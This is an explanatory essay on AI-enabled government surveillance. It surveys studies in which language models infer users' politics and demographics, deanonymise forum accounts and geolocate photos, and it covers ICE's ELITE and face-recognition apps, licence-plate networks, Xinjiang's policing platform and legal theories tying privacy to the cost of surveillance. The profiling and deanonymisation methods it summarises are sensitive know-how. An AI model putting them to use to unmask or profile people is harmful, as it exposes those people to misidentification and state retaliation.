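Openly political statements are easier to label than the people who post them. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) used the open model Llama 3.3 to sort statements into left and right, with 98% accuracy on one set and 84.5% on another. But a statement's label may not match the poster's politics, because people quote views they oppose and post arguments to mock them.

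In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave models only the usernames of 1,384 people on X who had earlier reported their age, gender, social class and politics in a survey. The models looked up the accounts and inferred these traits. GPT-4o was right more than half the time on every trait, and so was OpenAI's o3 except on politics, which had three options. GPT-4o was significantly less accurate about conservatives than about liberals and moderates. A government that used it to screen for political extremism would therefore make more mistakes about conservatives than about liberals, even if nobody intended it.

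In a smaller trial with dummy accounts, Alizadeh and colleagues found that the models also produced answers for accounts that X had suspended, where only a name and a picture remained visible. These answers were about as accurate on gender and politics as those for working accounts. The trial had too few accounts to prove much, but it suggests that the models' answers were guesses based on names and faces. A reader who saw only the answers could not tell that they were guesses.

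Private conversations reveal more. For *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) had Claude play 240 people, based on profiles from a US health survey, in chats about their troubles. Claude was told to treat personal details as private. A separate model then tried to recover 21 facts about each person from the chat. It made guesses about 33% to 41% of each profile, and its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. All but one of the chats exposed some sensitive fact about mental health, as would be expected given the subject. A model playing a patient may also give clearer hints than a real patient would, although Wang and colleagues found that their chats disclosed about as much as real counselling sessions.

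Accuracy varies by trait as well as by model. In *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026), GPT-5.2's descriptions of its users received high ratings less often for family composition and current home than for most other traits. Governments usually have records of both already.

### Photographs, video and speech

If the protester once posted a photograph from her kitchen window, an AI model might be able to work out where it was taken. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on pictures with no metadata. The best, GPT-4.1, placed 61% of one set within a kilometre of the true location. Those pictures resembled social media posts, and about 85% contained some text, such as a shop sign. On street scenes from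 around the world, the same model got within 100 kilometres only 12% of the time.

Current general-purpose AI models are moderately good at working out where a photograph was taken. In *Where or Who?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3.8 Flash placed 24% of a set of Flickr photographs within a kilometre of the correct location, and GPT-6.1 Sol placed 17%. On street views, they named the right country 66% and 58% of the time respectively. Specialised programs had appeared to do better, but the study found that they were partly recognising the photographer. Most of the test pictures came from people whose other pictures were in the programs' reference data. When those people's pictures were removed from the data, the leading program's score on the Flickr set fell from 33% to 12%, and both general models scored higher than the specialised programs. An off-the-shelf model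 may therefore be better than a specialised one at locating a picture by someone whose other pictures are not in the reference data.

These models still cannot locate most photographs to the street, but a rough location can be enough if other records narrow the choice. *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro placed 17% of another set of photographs within two kilometres and 57.5% within 25. An official could not find someone's home from her city alone, but could use the city to shorten a list of people with the right job and age.

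Recordings used to be especially hard to search because reviewing an hour of audio took about an hour. AI makes speech and video searchable by converting them into text or something similar. Speech recognition software produces a transcript, which a language model can translate and an analyst can then summarise or query like any other document. A model that can describe a photograph can also describe frames from a video camera, so an analyst can type "woman with a green rucksack" instead of watching the footage.

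Each conversion adds errors that are hard to detect later. If the software transcribes a word incorrectly because the room is noisy, or translates a joke literally, the next model processes the faulty text. An analyst who reads only the summary has no reason to check the recording. People whose accents or languages the software handles badly will have more mistakes in their files.

### What a million profiles would cost

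Profiling a million people at $1 to $4 each would cost $1 million to $4 million. The earlier example, at two hours per court file, required a thousand officials working for a year, which would cost $50 million even at a hypothetical $50,000 per official. Hiring a thousand officials would probably also attract attention, and some of them might object to the task.

The price covers one attempt by Lermen and colleagues' web-searching agent to identify one person from a profile. It does not include buying the data, storing it or paying anyone to check the answers. Failed attempts also cost money, so each correct identification on Hacker News cost between $1.50 and $6. An agency that already has names and wants summaries of its own files could skip the identification step, which might well be cheaper.

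The number of errors also grows with the number of people searched. If a million people were as easy to identify as the Hacker News users, the agent, at 90% precision, would name about 669,000 correctly and attach about 74,000 profiles to the wrong person. Most people are harder to identify, so a real search would find fewer of them and might be wrong more often.

Checking by hand would soon cost more than the model does. If an official spent 15 minutes on each of those 743,000 names, the work would take about 186,000 hours, or a year's work for 93 officials. An agency would be tempted to check only the cases it meant to act on, which would leave the other errors in its files.

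### A hundred targets in a million people

A low error rate can be badly misleading when the task is to find a few dangerous people in a population, rather than to identify a known account. Consider a hypothetical screen that looks for 100 targets among a million people. It flags 90% of the targets (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (its false-positive rate).

The screen flags 90 of the 100 targets and 9,999 of the other 999,900 people. Only 90 of its 10,089 flags are therefore correct, a precision of 0.9%. More than 99 of every 100 people flagged are innocent, even though the screen correctly clears 99% of innocent people, because innocent people far outnumber targets.

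This does not make the screen useless to an agency. Before it ran, one person in 10,000 was a target, and among those flagged it is one in 112. If a reviewer spent an hour on each flag, about five officials could get through them in a year. Further checks can improve the odds quickly, at least on paper:

| Stage | Targets still flagged | Others still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
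| First screen | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| A second check, equally accurate and independent | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| A third check of the same kind | 73 | 1 | 99% |

The benefit of repeated checks depends almost entirely on their being independent. A second model that reads the same posts will tend to make the same mistakes, because whatever misled the first model is still there. If the second model kept 81 of the targets but cleared only half of the innocent people still flagged, about 5,000 of them would remain and precision would be 1.6%. A useful check needs different evidence, such as records showing that the person was abroad at the time. Getting that evidence may mean looking more closely at thousands of innocent people. Each check also loses some of the targets, 27 of the 100 by the end of the table.

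An agency could instead set a stricter threshold and accept that it will miss most targets. Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one query in 10,000 had a true match, as in the example, one version of their matching method could still find about 9% of the true matches at 90% precision. Among a million people, that would mean nine correct matches and one wrong one.

The estimate is uncertain because the test was too small to confirm such a low error rate. To make only one mistake in a million, the method must almost never accept a match for somebody who has none, and the researchers tested only 5,000 such people. Even if the method made no mistakes on those 5,000, its true error rate could be as high as about 0.06%, or some 600 wrong matches in a million.

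### Why analysts may trust a flag too much

Patel warns of automation bias, the tendency to presume that a system's output is correct. She says an analyst may also fear being blamed for ignoring a correct flag more than for acting on a false one. This is a prediction about institutions, and she cites no experiments with analysts. Officials who see 111 false alarms for every real one could instead stop taking them seriously. The outcome probably depends on how much a mistake affects the official. An unnecessary border search, for example, delays the traveller by an hour but has little effect on the officer.

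A model's stated confidence is not always a reliable sign that its answer is right. Patel cites a study in which five language models overestimated the chance that they were right by 20% to 60%. Wen and Li got more mixed results. When they kept only the answers that the models had marked as high-confidence, the precision of the six strongest set-ups rose from 18–45% to 89–97%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in only 44% of the cases it marked "high", compared with 97% of those it marked "very high". Without web search, the precision of DeepSeek-V4 Flash's "very high" answers fell from 99% to 55%. An agency would have to test the exact system it uses and retest it after every change.

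A written explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive. When Wen and Li planted false details in interviews, several models flagged the contradictions and attributed them to transcription errors. They kept their original candidates, which were correct in those cases. But a model that has picked the wrong person could give an analyst an equally fluent explanation for dismissing contrary evidence. When the right name appeared in the search results but the model did not choose it, the model named another specific person 82% of the time.

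### What the models do not supply

Legal rules on access to data still matter because someone has to scan the court records, buy the phone log or get permission to open the tax return before a model can analyze them. The rules matter a little less for people with a public profile, because a model may have learned about those people in training. Without web search, three of the open models that Wen and Li tested identified between 15% and 28% of the people in the artificial interviews.

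A model also cannot establish what somebody intends to do. Every experiment described here had some way to check the answers, such as a LinkedIn link, a stated political party or the coordinates of a photograph. There is no such check for predictions of who will turn violent at the next protest. Few people ever do, so there are few examples to learn from. If officers stop someone beforehand, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. And if an agency tests its model against the people its analysts have already put on a watchlist, the test measures only whether the model agrees with the analysts.

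The 90% and 1% in the example were therefore generous assumptions. An agency could measure how often its software matches the protester's licence plate to the right car, but it would have great difficulty supporting a claim that the software detects future violence with 90% sensitivity.

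## Which governments use these tools, and for what?

The best evidence comes from American immigration enforcement, where agents have had to describe their software under oath in lawsuits. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), also publishes an inventory of its AI systems. Other governments disclose much less. Outsiders know about China's policing platforms largely through leaks, and they mostly have to infer what British intelligence agencies do.

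### A map of people to deport

Since June 2025, ICE officers have used ELITE, an app from the data-analysis company Palantir. DHS's inventory entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, describes it as a clerical aid. Commercial language models extract addresses from criminal records and warrants and put them into a standard form. Officers review the results and decide which to pursue.

Journalists have described a much broader tool. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, which drew on internal ICE material and sworn testimony, reports that the app shows potential deportation targets on a map and brings up a dossier on each one. IBTimes UK, which values the ELITE contract at $29.9 million, reports that a dossier contains a photograph, date of birth, immigration number and last known address, with a score from 0 to 100 for the address's reliability. Some of the addresses come from Medicaid, the public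 health insurance programme for people on low incomes, according to NPR's *ICE has spun a massive surveillance web* (2026).

A lawsuit in Oregon revealed how agents use the map. In October 2025, a team went to an apartment complex in Woodburn, a town with many farmworkers, after ICE's Portland office sent it "intelligence" about the site. One officer called the complex "target rich", meaning several vehicles there belonged to people with a criminal record or an "immigration nexus". Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* recounts from the judge's opinion that agents relayed plate numbers at random to a colleague, who ran them through a database. They followed a white van because they believed its registered owner was on a target list, though they had not confirmed who was driving.

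The agents detained a farmworker riding in the van. ICE moved her to a detention centre in Washington state the same day and released her within days, after her lawyers went to court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*.

In February 2026, Judge Mustafa Kasubhai found that ICE had probably been making unlawful arrests in Oregon. He cited testimony that leads from the ELITE app were generally "not accurate". Any earlier contact with the immigration authorities could count as an immigration nexus, even if the person had since become a citizen. Kasubhai barred agents from making immigration arrests in Oregon without a warrant unless they first had good reason to think the person would escape before they could get one. His order did not stop ICE from using the app. ICE said the arrests reflected no policy or pattern, according to Courthouse News, and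 the government appealed in April.

DHS labeled 35 of its law enforcement AI systems "high impact" in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). DHS says it did not include ELITE because the AI produces only addresses, which officers check before acting. This may describe the language model fairly, but the testimony was about the whole app, which helped officers decide where to look for people. An old address can send agents to the wrong place even if the model copied it correctly. The testimony does not establish whether the inaccurate leads came from the model, the scoring or out-of-date records.

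Checks by officers are a weaker safeguard when the officers are under pressure to make arrests, because they have a reason to act on leads they might otherwise drop. Another agent in the Oregon case testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day.

ICE also uses a language model to write a short summary of each tip from the public so that staff can find urgent ones faster, according to DHS's inventory entry *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*. A summary that leaves out the tipster's grudge against a neighbour could mislead an analyst, but the risk is probably smaller here because the analyst can read the original.

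### Face recognition in the street

ICE and CBP agents also carry Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a stranger's face with government photographs. The DHS inventory confirms that the Japanese company NEC supplies the technology, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) cites federal records that describe databases of more than 1.2 billion face images. One of these databases holds photographs that CBP took of people entering the country, according to Reason.

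According to the advocacy group Just Futures Law (2026), after a match an agent can see immigration judges' decisions, including any deportation order, and some information about family members. Illinois and Chicago allege in a lawsuit that agents have used the app more than 100,000 times, that nobody can decline a scan, and that DHS keeps the images for 15 years whether or not it arrests the person (complaint described in Biometric Update).

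The size of the database affects how often the app makes mistakes. Suppose the software confuses two strangers once in every 10 million comparisons. If an agent scans someone who is not in a database of 100 million people, the software will find about 10 false matches on average. DHS told NPR that it uses a "deliberately high matching threshold", which should reduce false matches but also make the software miss some true ones. Nobody can work out from the threshold alone how often agents in the street get a wrong answer.

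In the Woodburn case, an officer photographed the farmworker, and the app returned someone who looked like her. The officer could not tell whether they were the same woman, and another search returned a different person. Kasubhai noted in the opinion that only fingerprints could have settled who she was. Lawyers told NPR that agents had taken other clients into custody even though the app had failed to identify them, so the scan seems to have made little difference to those arrests.

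Agencies in the same department treat matches differently. When there is a problem with a match, CBP checks identity documents, according to a coalition letter published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025). ICE officials have treated a match as a definitive finding of citizenship status and could disregard a birth certificate that contradicts it, according to an outside report summarised by Biometric Update. A birth certificate would usually count for more, since it is a record about a named person and a match is an estimate of resemblance.

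Local police have made similar mistakes. In 2024, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, allegedly relied on a face recognition match alone to identify a cheque fraud suspect, Alain Vizcay Osorio. Police arrested and jailed him, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reported. If the complaint is right that department policy already treated a match as only a lead, the detective ignored a sound rule.

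ICE has also produced a version of its app for local officers who help with immigration enforcement. After a scan, the app displays an instruction either to contact ICE or to let the person go, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. This may limit how much personal data local police can see, but officers who see only an instruction also have less information to question it with.

### Networks of licence-plate readers

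A plate reader photographs each passing car, converts the plate to text and stores it with the time and place. An officer can then look up where a car has been or receive an alert when it next passes a camera. Flock Safety sells these cameras to American police forces and lets the forces share access to the records. An officer who does not know the plate can also search Flock's software with a description in ordinary English, such as "blue pickup with a ladder on the roof".

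As with the court files, police then don't need a name to start from. They could search for vehicles with a certain bumper sticker and get a list of drivers who share an opinion.

Federal agencies use these networks without owning most of the cameras. NPR found that DHS staff have direct access to some networks and reach others through local police. In May 2025, ICE also paid Thomson Reuters $5 million for a subscription to license plate data. In *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State* (Epstein, 2026), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts argues that federal agencies often benefit when local police expand their surveillance. A town council that buys cameras to find stolen cars may therefore be helping with deportations, even if its members oppose them.

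Police have used Flock's network to create a pretext for a search. *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) cites a case in which officers tracked a man across state lines so they could stop him and search his car for cannabis.

According to a 404 Media investigation quoted by Cushing in *border patrol*, Border Patrol analysts study Americans' financial activity and other data, then pass names to local police, who pull over drivers whom nobody suspects of a specific crime. A driver may think the stop was about a broken tail light. If the police find nothing and let the driver go, a judge is unlikely to review the analysis behind the stop.

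### Reading posts and unmasking critics

The DHS inventory lists a system for "Open Source and Social Media Analysis", so the department officially acknowledges using AI on public posts. It has also spent millions on software that detects sentiment and emotion in those posts, according to The Conversation's *US government ramps up mass surveillance with help of AI tech*. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, ICE has planned for contractors to monitor social media continuously and return results by set deadlines, though a plan is weaker evidence of use than a working system.

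Visa holders may face the most direct consequences. In early 2025, news reports described "catch and revoke", an "AI-fueled" programme under which officials reviewed foreign students' social media accounts and could cancel their visas. Epstein says the State Department later extended social media screening to visa applicants. A model's mistake about a student's politics, like those found in the experiments above, could lead to the student losing their visa.

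DHS can more reliably identify a pseudonymous critic by sending an administrative subpoena to the company that runs the website. In September 2025 Meta told Sherman Austin, who runs an Instagram account about ICE activity, that the government wanted his account information. Days earlier he had shared a post identifying an ICE agent, partly from a name tag in a photograph taken in public. The reason listed on the subpoena was "Officer Safety/Doxing". Austin was open about running the account, but DHS also sought the names behind anonymous accounts that had collaborated on the post.

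Austin and one of the anonymous users asked a court to block the subpoenas, and DHS withdrew both. An ACLU lawyer told NPR that DHS had withdrawn its subpoenas in every challenge he knew of. The withdrawals protected the users but meant that no judge decided whether the subpoenas were lawful. Meta's email gave Austin a chance to object. If officials instead used a language model to identify the account, at a few dollars per attempt, no company would be there to warn him.

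### The people who watched ICE

During Operation Metro Surge, the immigration campaign in Minnesota in the winter of 2025–26, residents followed agents' vehicles and filmed arrests. One evening in January, an agent leaned out of a car, called a woman named Emily by name and read her home address from a phone. She was afraid to drive home and waited in a restaurant for hours. NPR reported that more than 30 people described similar encounters in sworn statements for an ACLU lawsuit. In September, a federal judge dismissed what appears to be the same suit (O'Neal (2026), in *ACLU ICE lawsuit over use of force during Operation Metro Surge dismissed*).

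Agents may have found these names with very simple technology. Another observer, Elle, said that officers addressed her by her wife's name, and the car she was driving was registered to her wife. This suggests they had looked up the licence plate, since face recognition would have been unlikely to confuse the two women. Police could look up registrations long before language models existed, but agents can now do it from a phone while the driver is in front of them, and use the result to frighten that person.

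The dispute is sharper over whether DHS keeps the information. In Maine, an agent told a woman who was filming him, "we have a nice little database, and now you're considered a domestic terrorist." ICE's acting director told Congress there was no database of protesters. But EPIC's *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit by the campaign group and three observers, quotes a memo that told agents to record images, licence plates and identifications of "agitators" and "protestors" on one consolidated form. It alleges that DHS kept such records and revoked observers' membership of fast-track travel programmes in retaliation.

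The denial could be literally true even if much of the allegation is too, because an agency can store a record about a protester in a general system without building a database of protesters. Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, reports that court records from Maine indicate how ICE's records about a person can feed into CBP's border screening. The court records do not establish that this is why any particular traveller lost a privilege. Two Instagram users with large followings told NPR that they had lost privileges after criticising ICE, but NPR could not establish a link.

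It is hard to say how much all this reduces protest. Emily's fear is direct evidence of an effect on one person, but reporters naturally spoke to people who had frightening encounters and were willing to talk about them. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, call face recognition integral to the Minnesota campaign and cite the city's estimates of 4,000 arrests and a $700 million cost, but those figures cover the whole campaign. Much of the harm would probably have occurred without the app, because people also feared the agents' use of force.

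### Xinjiang's flags

In Xinjiang, a region of western China with a large Uyghur Muslim population, police have used software to identify suspects on a far larger scale. In 2019, Human Rights Watch published its findings from reverse-engineering a police app connected to the region's Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The platform combined checkpoint and camera records with phone data and officials' notes from home visits. It treated ordinary behaviour, such as using a lot of electricity, avoiding the neighbours or leaving home by the back door, as suspicious and flagged people for officers to investigate.

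According to a leaked official bulletin, China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform flagged about 24,000 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and the authorities sent more than 15,000 of them to internment camps, which the bulletin called "education and training". This is stronger evidence than outsiders usually have about such systems, because officials were reporting to one another.

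Much of the platform seems to have used simple rules rather than sophisticated AI, and it needed many officials to collect data and check names. Language models could take over some of that work. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned a ChatGPT user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, who wanted help with a proposal to compare travel bookings with police records and warn of movements by "high-risk" Uyghurs. The request does not show that police have built such a tool.

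*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares the Xinjiang platform with Flock's network and with systems in Britain, the Netherlands, Israel and Russia. It found some of the same features in democracies and autocracies, including the reuse of administrative data for policing and human checks that users ignored. The comparison can help find weak points in a design. But the paper chose its six systems partly because enough public information about them existed, and it set aside differences in scale and purpose, so a shared feature doesn't mean that two systems are similarly dangerous. Osorio, for example, could sue the detective who arrested him, and a court has let the case continue.

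### British intelligence agencies

Britain's intelligence agencies hold bulk personal datasets, large files about people most of whom are of no intelligence interest. When the campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about these datasets in 2016, its legal officer said the data could include medical and financial records and the petitions people had signed, The Intercept (2016) reported. Language models would be well suited to analyzing such files.

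Whether the agencies use AI this way is uncertain. In November 2026, Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* concluded that they appear to use it to make sense of huge quantities of public and private data, and that the software can "likely" analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. The group inferred this from leaked documents, procurement notices and public statements. In one such statement, in 2024, the heads of the CIA and Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, said their agencies used AI to summarise and to find key information in a "sea of data". That confirms a general use, but not the more specific abilities.

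Brian Leveson, a former judge who has overseen British surveillance powers, warned that AI could bring far more people into an investigation than was previously possible, according to Computer Weekly. The same article describes a survey of 3,554 British adults in which more people supported than opposed a national security agency processing data, even identifiable medical data. Respondents may have had a terrorism investigation in mind, and might feel differently about a file on everyone who signed a petition.

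### Evidence that the tools help

The case for using these tools is that police and intelligence agencies already have more information than they can read. RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, consulted officials, companies and civil society for a study and concluded that AI can find connections in large datasets that people would miss. People can die when a connection is missed, and an analyst who reads ten files a day will miss many. Even Epstein, who wants much tighter limits, accepts that some of the tools have valid police uses.

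London's Metropolitan Police attributed 962 arrests to live face recognition in the year to September 2025, and counted 10 false alerts among more than three million faces. Its cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for, which is much easier than identifying anyone from a billion images. These are the force's own numbers, and some of the people arrested would have been caught anyway. Still, the figures are some evidence that a narrow search for known people can work well.

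Bulk collection has a poorer record. After Edward Snowden revealed the NSA's programme, the agency struggled to give Congress examples of its success and could cite only one case, an $8,500 donation to the Somali militant group al-Shabab, writes Ball, who reported on the Snowden files. He thinks the NSA had collected more than it could analyse. If he is right, its poor results are weak evidence of how bulk collection will perform in future, because AI makes it possible to analyse much more data. But they do show that an agency can defend a programme for years without knowing whether it is useful.

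The public evidence doesn't allow a fair comparison of the benefits and harms of immigration tools. The ELITE entry lists better leads and less manual work as expected benefits, but gives no figures for either. To judge the app, an outsider would need to know how many leads officers followed, how many led to the right person and how many people they stopped by mistake. The department whose officers could supply this information told NPR it "will not reveal law enforcement methods or tactics".

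Courts can sometimes force the government to disclose more, but the process is slow. In a California case about immigration arrests, a judge ordered forensic copies of the phones agents had used during operations. When the government did not comply, the judge held it in contempt and fined it $500 a day, according to Law360's *Fed. Gov't Held In Contempt By Judge Over ICE Phone Data*.

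## Should the law change when watching people becomes cheap?

Much of what these agencies do would be lawful, and unremarkable, if an officer did it by hand to one suspect. Police could always look up a licence plate or read a stranger's forum posts. They can now do it to thousands of people at little cost, and several American scholars argue that this is itself a reason to tighten the rules. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

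1. When watching people was expensive, the expense limited surveillance about as effectively as a law would have.
2. Legislators and judges wrote the rules with that limit in place, so they had no need to spell it out.
3. Technology has removed the limit, although nobody decided that it should go.
4. The law should therefore supply a replacement.

The conclusion also depends on the old limit having been worth keeping, which does not follow from a fall in cost alone. For example, the printing press removed a limit on how many people could read a pamphlet, and few people would want that limit back.

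### Rights that nobody wrote down

*Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007) gives the fullest account of how the cost of an action can restrain people as a law would. Surden starts from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's definition of a right to be left alone as other people's duty to refrain from doing something. He reasons that if what matters is that others refrain, a law is only one way to bring that about, and a physical barrier such as a garden fence is another.

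Surden is more interested in obstacles that exist only because of the current state of technology, which he calls latent structural constraints, than in those built on purpose, such as fences. Paper court files are one of his examples. Another, in 2007, was sequencing a stranger's DNA to learn which diseases they might develop, which was so expensive that legislators could put off deciding whether to forbid it.

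Surden calls the loss of such an obstacle a "rights-shift". It has the same effect as repealing a privacy law, except that a repeal is visible and people can argue about it beforehand. He adds that campaigners who notice the shift can ask legislators to preserve an old right, which is politically easier than asking for a new one.

Surden wants policymakers to ask which cost a technology lowers, what unwanted behaviour that cost was preventing, and how else society could prevent it while allowing the technology's other uses. The last question matters because cost stops useful enquiries along with harmful ones. He therefore recommends a principle of "least constraint", under which the law restricts only conduct known to be harmful. For court files, that might mean letting anyone use a language model to read a case while forbidding an agency to list every tenant who mentioned an illness.

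### Keeping the balance of power

Orin Kerr (2011) argues in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* that American judges have been making this kind of correction for about a century. He imagines a "Year Zero" in which neither police nor criminals have any tools. Officers may watch people in public and question them, but they need probable cause to make an arrest and usually a warrant to enter a home. These rules give the police a certain amount of power, and every new tool changes it. In his account, judges try to keep that power constant by tightening the rules when a tool helps the police and loosening them when it helps criminals.

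His clearest examples involve police devices. In the early 1980s, officers hid radio transmitters called beepers in goods that suspects were carrying. The Supreme Court let them follow a beeper on public roads without a warrant, because an officer in a car could have seen the same journey. A year later it required a warrant for monitoring a beeper inside a home. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), agents in the street pointed a thermal imager at a house to detect heat from marijuana grow lamps. The Court called this a search because the agents would otherwise have had to go inside.

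Kerr also defends the practice. He argues that judges have little evidence about how a new rule will work but have experience with the old one. Similarly, someone who was comfortable in a light jacket and hears that the temperature has dropped will pick a heavier one without calculating heat loss. Kerr claims only that the original balance was stable, not that it was ideal. Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment* reports that he has since called equilibrium adjustment "the Supreme Court's adopted methodology" and cited *Carpenter* as part of his proof.

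### The tenfold test

Kerr's theory does not say how large a change must be before judges should respond. Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, offer a number. If a new technique costs a tenth or less of what the same surveillance cost without it, they propose, its use violates a reasonable expectation of privacy and is therefore a search. (The title comes from Justice Samuel Alito's joke in *United States v. Jones*, the Supreme Court's 2012 case on GPS tracking, that only a very tiny constable hidden in a coach could have done the same job in the eighteenth century.)

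Bankston and Soltani estimate that an FBI agent costs $50 an hour. Following a car secretly through a city takes five agents in five cars, so that one is in position whichever way the target turns. With $25 an hour for running the cars, the total is $275 an hour, however long the pursuit lasts. A GPS tracker costs $240 for any period up to a month, which covers four hours of agents' time to attach and remove it and a $40 service fee. Its hourly cost therefore falls as the tracking gets longer. The well-known figures of $0.36 an hour for GPS and $0.04 an hour for a phone assume 28 days of tracking, the period in *Jones*.

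| Method | Per hour, over one day | Per hour, over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret pursuit, five cars | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| Beeper, one car | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS tracker | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from T-Mobile | $4.17 | $4.17 | $2,800 |
| Phone location from Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

Over 28 days, a beeper costs more than a third as much as the five cars, so it passes the test. GPS costs about one three-hundredth as much as a beeper, so it fails. These results match the Supreme Court's decisions about each device on public roads, and Bankston and Soltani count that in the test's favour. But a threshold of three or of two hundred would also have matched those decisions, and they admit that their choice of ten is "somewhat arbitrary".

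A better argument for considering cost is that it limits how many people police can follow. The FBI had about 3,000 GPS trackers in use when the Supreme Court decided *Jones*. Bankston and Soltani calculate that following as many targets in person would have taken 15,000 agents, more than the 13,785 the bureau employed.

### Applying the test to public posts

Bankston and Soltani leave data mining to later work, but their method is easy to apply to the protester's forum posts. If she has written 150,000 words, a human agent reading 250 words a minute would need ten hours, which costs $500 at their rate. The AI agent that identified forum users cost at most $4 per profile, including web searches. The cost has fallen at least 125-fold, so under their test the government seems to conduct a search when it has a model read posts she published for anyone to see.

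The test would first have to be extended to reach her posts, which were always cheap to acquire, because Bankston and Soltani count only the cost of acquiring information, not the cost of reviewing it. The extension seems fair, since an archive that nobody has time to read does little harm. But the extended test covers too much. Typing a suspect's name into a search engine is also far more than ten times cheaper than going through newspaper archives by hand, and hardly anyone thinks an officer needs a warrant to do it.

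But a ratio leaves out the starting price. Any police chief would hesitate to spend $184,800 following one man for a month, though not to spend $500 reading one woman's posts. As with the courthouse files, the old cost mattered for whole populations. Reading a million people's posts would have cost $500 million, and would now cost $4 million at most.

Bankston and Soltani's more general rule handles this better than their shortcut does. It concerns information that was once "impossible or prohibitively costly" to obtain, and they say that cost need not be the only factor. It makes sense to apply the rule to the cost of the whole programme. An officer who has a model summarise one suspect's posts has probably not broken the rule, but an agency that has it profile everyone on the forum may have.

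### Was the old limit only luck?

One objection is that the protection was an accident. People were hard to follow in 1970 because tracking devices were poor, and nobody had promised that this would last. Surden concedes much of this, writing that society often comes to rely on such obstacles "arbitrarily", as a by-product of whatever technology happens to exist.

The best reply is that the lack of a legal ban was an accident too. A legislature that never banned profiling every citizen from public writings had not decided to allow it, because the question had not come up, so the matter remains open. Surden mostly asks only that policymakers consider whether an interest deserves protection. He also suggests that campaigners describe the interest as an existing right, which goes further than the argument supports.

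It is also doubtful that cost ever restrained surveillance as well as law. Surden thinks cost works better in one respect, because people can break a law and face punishment later but cannot do what is technically impossible. That advantage rarely applied to surveillance, which was usually possible but expensive. The expense limited how many people the state could watch, but not whom it chose. A police force that could afford ten surveillance teams could send them after ten murderers or ten protest organisers.

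Requiring a warrant would protect an unpopular individual better than the cost of surveillance did, because officers must give a judge a reason for choosing that person. It might protect a crowd less well than cost did if judges approve applications quickly and in large numbers.

### Criminals have new tools too

Kerr's theory can also support giving the police more power, which privacy campaigners may not like. When cars became common in the 1920s, smugglers could lock illegal alcohol inside a vehicle that looked like thousands of others and drive away quickly. In *Carroll v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court let officers search a car without a warrant, which Kerr sees as an adjustment in favour of the police. Telephones likewise let conspirators plan crimes without meeting where an officer might see them. Someone could argue that encrypted messages and anonymous accounts have also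 made crimes easier to hide, and that AI analysis only restores what the police had lost.

Scott Greenfield, a criminal defence lawyer, objected to how Kerr framed the contest. In a passage quoted in *Scott Greenfield reviews Orin Kerr's new article* (Blackman, 2011), he argued that the balance should be between police and citizens. The Fourth Amendment protects everyone, and the public rarely hears about the law-abiding people police search.

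The car cases support Greenfield more than they might seem to. The judges let officers search a car without a warrant only if they had probable cause to believe that it held evidence or contraband. This made it easier to search a suspect's car but did not let police search every car on the road. By analogy, criminals' use of encryption might justify giving investigators more power over suspects, but it gives no reason to analyse the posts of people who are not suspects.

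Paul Ohm, another law professor, suggested a measure that would count both sides' gains. As Bankston and Soltani describe it, solving a crime should take as long on average today as it did in the past. This can be measured, but few people would want a murder to take as long to solve as it did in 1970. "Balance" is therefore an incomplete goal. People want to preserve freedom from unjustified intrusion, and a tool that finds murderers faster without examining anyone else does not threaten that freedom.

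### Which baseline, and at whose prices?

The result of a cost test depends on which old method a court compares with the new one. Bankston and Soltani compare GPS with beepers, the previous generation of technology. If the police use a GPS tracker for only twelve hours, it still costs $240. On their assumptions, a beeper would cost $1,460, about six times as much, so under the test there has been no search. But following the suspect with five cars would cost $3,300, almost fourteen times as much, so against that baseline the same twelve hours of GPS tracking are a search.

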